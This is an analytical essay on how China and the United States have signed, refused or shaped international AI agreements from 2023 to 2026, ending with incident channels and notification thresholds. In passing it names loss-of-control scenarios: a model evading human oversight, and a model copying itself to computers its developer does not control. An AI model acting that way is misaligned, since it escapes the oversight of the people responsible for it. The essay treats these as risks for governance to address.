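| Mar and July 2024 | Two UN resolutions, on trustworthy AI and on capacity-building | Co-sponsored the first, led the second | Led the first, co-sponsored the second | Justice or influence |
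| Sept 2024 | Blueprint on military AI | Attended, did not endorse | Endorsed | Influence or justice |
| Nov 2024 | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons | Affirmed | Affirmed | Survival |
| Feb 2025 | Paris statement on inclusive AI | Signed | Refused | Justice |
| Aug 2025 | UN scientific panel and dialogue | Joined the consensus | Let it pass | Any |
| Feb 2026 | Vote on the panel's members | For | Against | Any |
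| July 2026 | WAICO's founding agreement | Led | Did not join | Justice or influence |
| Sept 2026 | US–China AI dialogue and incident channel | Agreed | Agreed | Survival |
| Nov 2026 | Human involvement in military AI decisions | Agreed, according to Washington | Agreed | Survival |

WAICO's founding agreement is the only treaty in the table.

### Bletchley and Seoul

On 1 November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed a declaration about frontier AI models. They wrote that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, and might be hard to control because people don't fully understand them.

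In the text, the governments also mentioned human rights, the digital divide and the United Nations' development goals, and accepted that rules may differ with national circumstances. A Chinese official could have signed for the sake of those lines. But the governments agreed to identify the risks that worried them all and to build policies to deal with them, as we would expect if the survival reading is right.

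China's invitation also had value in itself, since some British politicians had wanted to withdraw it. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, reserved part of the summit for like-minded countries. On the second day, a group of these countries, without China, backed a plan to test new models before release.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, is harder to reconcile with the survival reading. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union promised to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. Their examples included a model that helps somebody make biological or chemical weapons and one that evades human oversight. Chinese officials attended but didn't sign. A government that wanted only to survive should have preferred this text to Bletchley's, because it came closer to an enforceable rule.

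China's government doesn't seem to have explained its decision. It may not have wanted to join that group of countries. A day earlier, leaders from ten countries and the European Union, all of them American allies or partners, had agreed to link their AI safety institutes, and China had no such institute at the time. Zhipu AI, a Beijing company, signed the safety commitments that companies made at the same summit, which it probably wouldn't have done if its government objected to discussing AI safety.

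### The blueprint and the nuclear sentence

Seoul hosted another meeting that September, on AI in the armed forces. About sixty governments endorsed a *Blueprint for Action*, which covers topics ranging from legal reviews of new weapons to training for the people who use them. It also calls for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and for preventing AI from helping terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction. China had endorsed a vaguer text at the first of these meetings, in The Hague in 2023, but it didn't endorse the blueprint and gave no detailed reason.

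Two months later, on 16 November 2024, Xi met President Biden in Lima, and they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. So China's objection to the blueprint can't have been to human control of nuclear weapons. Beijing may have objected to the rest of the text, which covered much more of ordinary military work, or to the hosts, who were mostly American partners.

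The Lima sentence passes the survival test and contains no other demand. No developing country gained from it, and China obtained no clause about chips in exchange. Biden had only two months left in office, so China had little to gain by pleasing him. On 2 December his administration tightened the chip controls again. China retaliated the next day by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but it did not withdraw the sentence about nuclear weapons.

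The promise may have been easy for China to make. Its leaders have always kept tight central control of their nuclear weapons, and a Party that insists on commanding the army is unlikely to want to hand that command to a machine. The sentence also covers only the decision to fire. If an AI system that watches for missiles reports an attack and a leader has six minutes to respond, a human still makes the decision, but he may have no way to check the report. A government serious about survival would also want rules for the warning system.

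When the meeting on military AI moved to Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries there signed the resulting document, and neither China nor the United States was among them. China's refusal to sign in 2024 therefore looks less unusual than it did at the time. Great powers often dislike military rules drafted by smaller countries.

### Paris and the United Nations

The Paris statement of February 2025 is about jobs, energy use, access to AI and the dangers of a few companies controlling the market. It mentions safety mostly as one adjective among several. Around sixty governments, including China's, signed it, but the United States and Britain refused. British officials complained that it lacked practical detail on global governance and didn't deal properly with national security. Vice-President Vance had told the summit that too much regulation could kill the AI industry.

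China therefore signed a text with little about catastrophe and a lot about inclusion, nine months after declining one with the opposite emphasis. Anyone who accepts the justice reading would expect this. Someone who accepts the influence reading could add that China gave up nothing by signing alongside France and India when the United States did not.

The United States and China cooperated more at the United Nations in 2024. In March the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which China co-sponsored. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capacity, which the United States co-sponsored. Both passed without a vote, and neither covers military uses. The Chinese resolution includes a call for an "open, fair, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". The United States was restricting sales of advanced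 chips to China at the time, so it presumably thought this wording did not commit it to anything.

The scientific panel came next. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments asked the president of the General Assembly to appoint two people to lead negotiations on it. ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity* records that one was to come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The Assembly created the panel in August 2025, again without a vote. Its forty scientists summarise research on the risks and benefits of civilian AI but may not tell governments what to do. Governments can discuss the results in a second new body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

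In February 2026 the Assembly voted on the list of scientists. China and 116 other states voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the United Nations' mandate. We can infer very little from China's vote, because a government would vote for such a panel whether it feared extinction, wanted fairness or enjoyed seeing the United States almost alone. The American vote is more informative. The panel can only summarise research, which is about as mild as an international institution's role can be, so Washington was objecting to the principle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government totally rejected efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

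At the new dialogue's first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments each promoted their own industry. According to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the Americans argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, and the Chinese presented their cheap open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality.

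Beijing also adds more of its own vocabulary when its partners are sympathetic. In September 2025 the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic grouping of China, Russia and their neighbours, issued a declaration on AI. Its leaders opened by invoking respect for diverse civilisations and the pursuit of common development, as Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* shows. They also supported a central role for the United Nations and welcomed the resolution on capacity-building, according to GMT8 Press (2025). The Lima sentence contains none of this. China's diplomats evidently want such language in international texts but can agree to texts without it.

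### WAICO

Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI in July 2025 to support "open, inclusive and equitable" development and governance, in the words of China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China* reports that Ma Zhaoxu, a senior foreign ministry official, expected it to begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines. By June 2026, however, the government was describing it mainly as a response to the Global South's call to close the digital divide, as CGTN (2026) reported.

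Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Its stated aim is to guide AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). The agreement sets up a Council to make decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out. The Council may also create working groups and admit other states and organisations as observers, according to SESEC.

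Safety is one of WAICO's aims, but it is hard to find in the organisation's plans. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) ("The World AI Cooperation Organization will focus on three areas of work"), a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, puts helping countries acquire AI and the skills to use it first. WAICO will also match countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and support the United Nations' plans for digital cooperation and development. Countries can agree to all of this without fearing a catastrophe. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists WAICO's main functions as common technical standards, systems that work together, and open source. Common standards could include tests for dangerous abilities, so a working group might eventually take up loss of control.

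These accounts describe no obligation for members to report accidents or admit inspectors. CCTV presents the lack of obligations as an advantage, assuring governments that membership won't affect their cooperation with others or put "unnecessary" limits on their AI. That is a sensible way to recruit members, but it would make it difficult to close a reckless laboratory.

Eight more governments signed at the end of July. Dominica signed on the 30th and seven others, including Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania, on the 31st, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That brings SESEC's count to 37 members, though China's foreign ministry gave the number as 38 in November. The members include Russia, Cuba and Belarus, which are on bad terms with Washington, but also Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, which signed the Bletchley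 Declaration. No European Union member has joined, nor have Britain, Japan and India. China is the only member with companies close to the frontier of AI development.

The reasons for joining WAICO are easy to understand. RCC, a communications body for post-Soviet states, welcomes the organization because its rules might consider the needs of countries that are still building their own digital industries. An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW said China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries". That portrayal may be self-serving, but it can still be useful to a minister who needs engineers trained.

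Critics worry that the training will make countries dependent on Chinese technology. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative and asks whether members will shape it or simply adopt Chinese standards. A country that has written its rules around Chinese technology will find it expensive to buy anything else. Countries that built their telephone networks or railways to a foreign standard were in the same position, and some of them benefited, but the arrangement does give the supplier influence.

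China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports. According to the business news site Yicai (2026), the foreign ministry said that China was the first to ratify and that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation with the Global South. China's only binding commitment in the table is therefore to the part of its account that has least to do with survival. It would be unfair to infer too much from this, though, since nobody has offered China a binding treaty on loss of control.

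### Washington and Beijing

The two governments held their first official talks about AI, a meeting on its risks, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of the technology, and the Chinese side complained about American restrictions on it, including those on chips. China had agreed to meet despite these restrictions.

In July 2024 China suspended talks with the United States on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. China might one day do the same with talks on AI.

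In Beijing in May 2026, Xi and President Trump agreed to open a new dialogue on AI between their governments. The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes commerce ministry spokesman He Yadong, who mentioned the session after tariffs and a proposed trade council. Including AI in the trade negotiations made it easy to exchange concessions on safety for concessions on commerce, since the same negotiators handled both. But He Yadong didn't mention chips or make the dialogue depend on any other result.

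At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council called them an "AI Dialogue".

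The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, although the term sounds like a response to fears of a machine that outwits humanity. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese nevertheless continued to use "AI".

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, explained the plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). All of this passes the survival test. But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that neither side promised to slow down. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted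 to keep America's lead.

Xi and Trump met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies. Xi asked the two countries to deal with AI's security risks together and to keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the summit he opposed global regulation of AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders nevertheless agreed on "minimum guardrails", a phrase that each side can interpret as it likes.

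Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026) reports that Bessent said AI should not act by itself in "major military actions" and insisted that this had nothing to do with competition. If Bessent's account is accurate, the agreement goes well beyond the Lima sentence. But an official's summary on television is weaker evidence than a sentence both governments have published, and the two governments could easily disagree later about which actions are major.

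The United States had tightened its limits on AI chips shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. Beijing did not call off the safety talks, though this was an obvious moment to do so if it had made them conditional on chips. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes Trump and Xi holding hands and embracing while the disputes over chips and export controls remained unsettled. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts expect the new limits to test the improvement in relations, so safety talks may not stay separate from the chip dispute.

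China did gain other things. BigGo Finance reports that the talks in Shenzhen covered about $60 billion in tariff reductions and an extension of the trade truce. Xi may have agreed to the military promise partly to protect that bargain, or because he thought the promise was worth having in itself. We can't tell which from the record, but it shows that he was willing to discuss safety without getting what he wanted on chips.

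This record can be compared with the two imaginary treaty clauses that introduced the survival test. By the end of November 2026, China and the United States had affirmed human control of nuclear weapons and agreed to build a channel that might be used to warn of lost control of AI. Washington has accepted nothing like the clause on development paths and chip sales.

The American government has changed its position less than this suggests. It still rejects rules from any world body, as Trump said again in Shenzhen, and it wants to stay ahead. But in 2026 it began to make arrangements about AI with China, its main rival. Beijing would rather have the United Nations in charge and the chip controls lifted, but it has so far accepted bilateral arrangements without either. So for now, an agreement about survival has to be small enough that Washington doesn't see it as global governance, and China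 has to tolerate the chip controls while it lasts.

### What a signature costs

A government can easily sign a promise it doesn't mean if nobody will check whether it keeps it. The United States, for example, put its name to a resolution against discrimination in business. So China's signature at Bletchley, or its agreement in Lima, is only modest evidence that its leaders fear the dangers the texts describe.

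Refusals tell us a bit more, because a government that refuses gives up some easily earned goodwill. China refused twice in Seoul in 2024, and the United States refused in Paris and over the scientific panel. But a government may refuse because it dislikes the hosts or the contents, and these four refusals don't establish that either government is indifferent to survival. In October 2024, anyone who judged China by its refusal to endorse the blueprint would have wrongly concluded that Beijing wanted to let machines launch nuclear weapons.

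The incident channel could eventually supply better evidence, since using it would be unpleasant. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that nobody outside the two governments yet knows who will answer it, how serious an incident has to be, or what happens after a warning. The channel also works only if someone answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon.

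Governments have solved the problem of thresholds before. Five months after Chernobyl, they adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which both the Soviet Union and China joined. A state must notify others if an accident has released, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect safety there. It must report details including the time, place and probable cause. States can join the convention without agreeing about socialism, trade or the right to develop.

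An AI version would need a similar threshold, such as a model copying itself to computers that its developer doesn't control. It would also need governments willing to admit that this had happened to them. A government that reported an escape from one of its own laboratories would embarrass its companies and might lose them customers, so its rivals would have good reason to believe that it was frightened.
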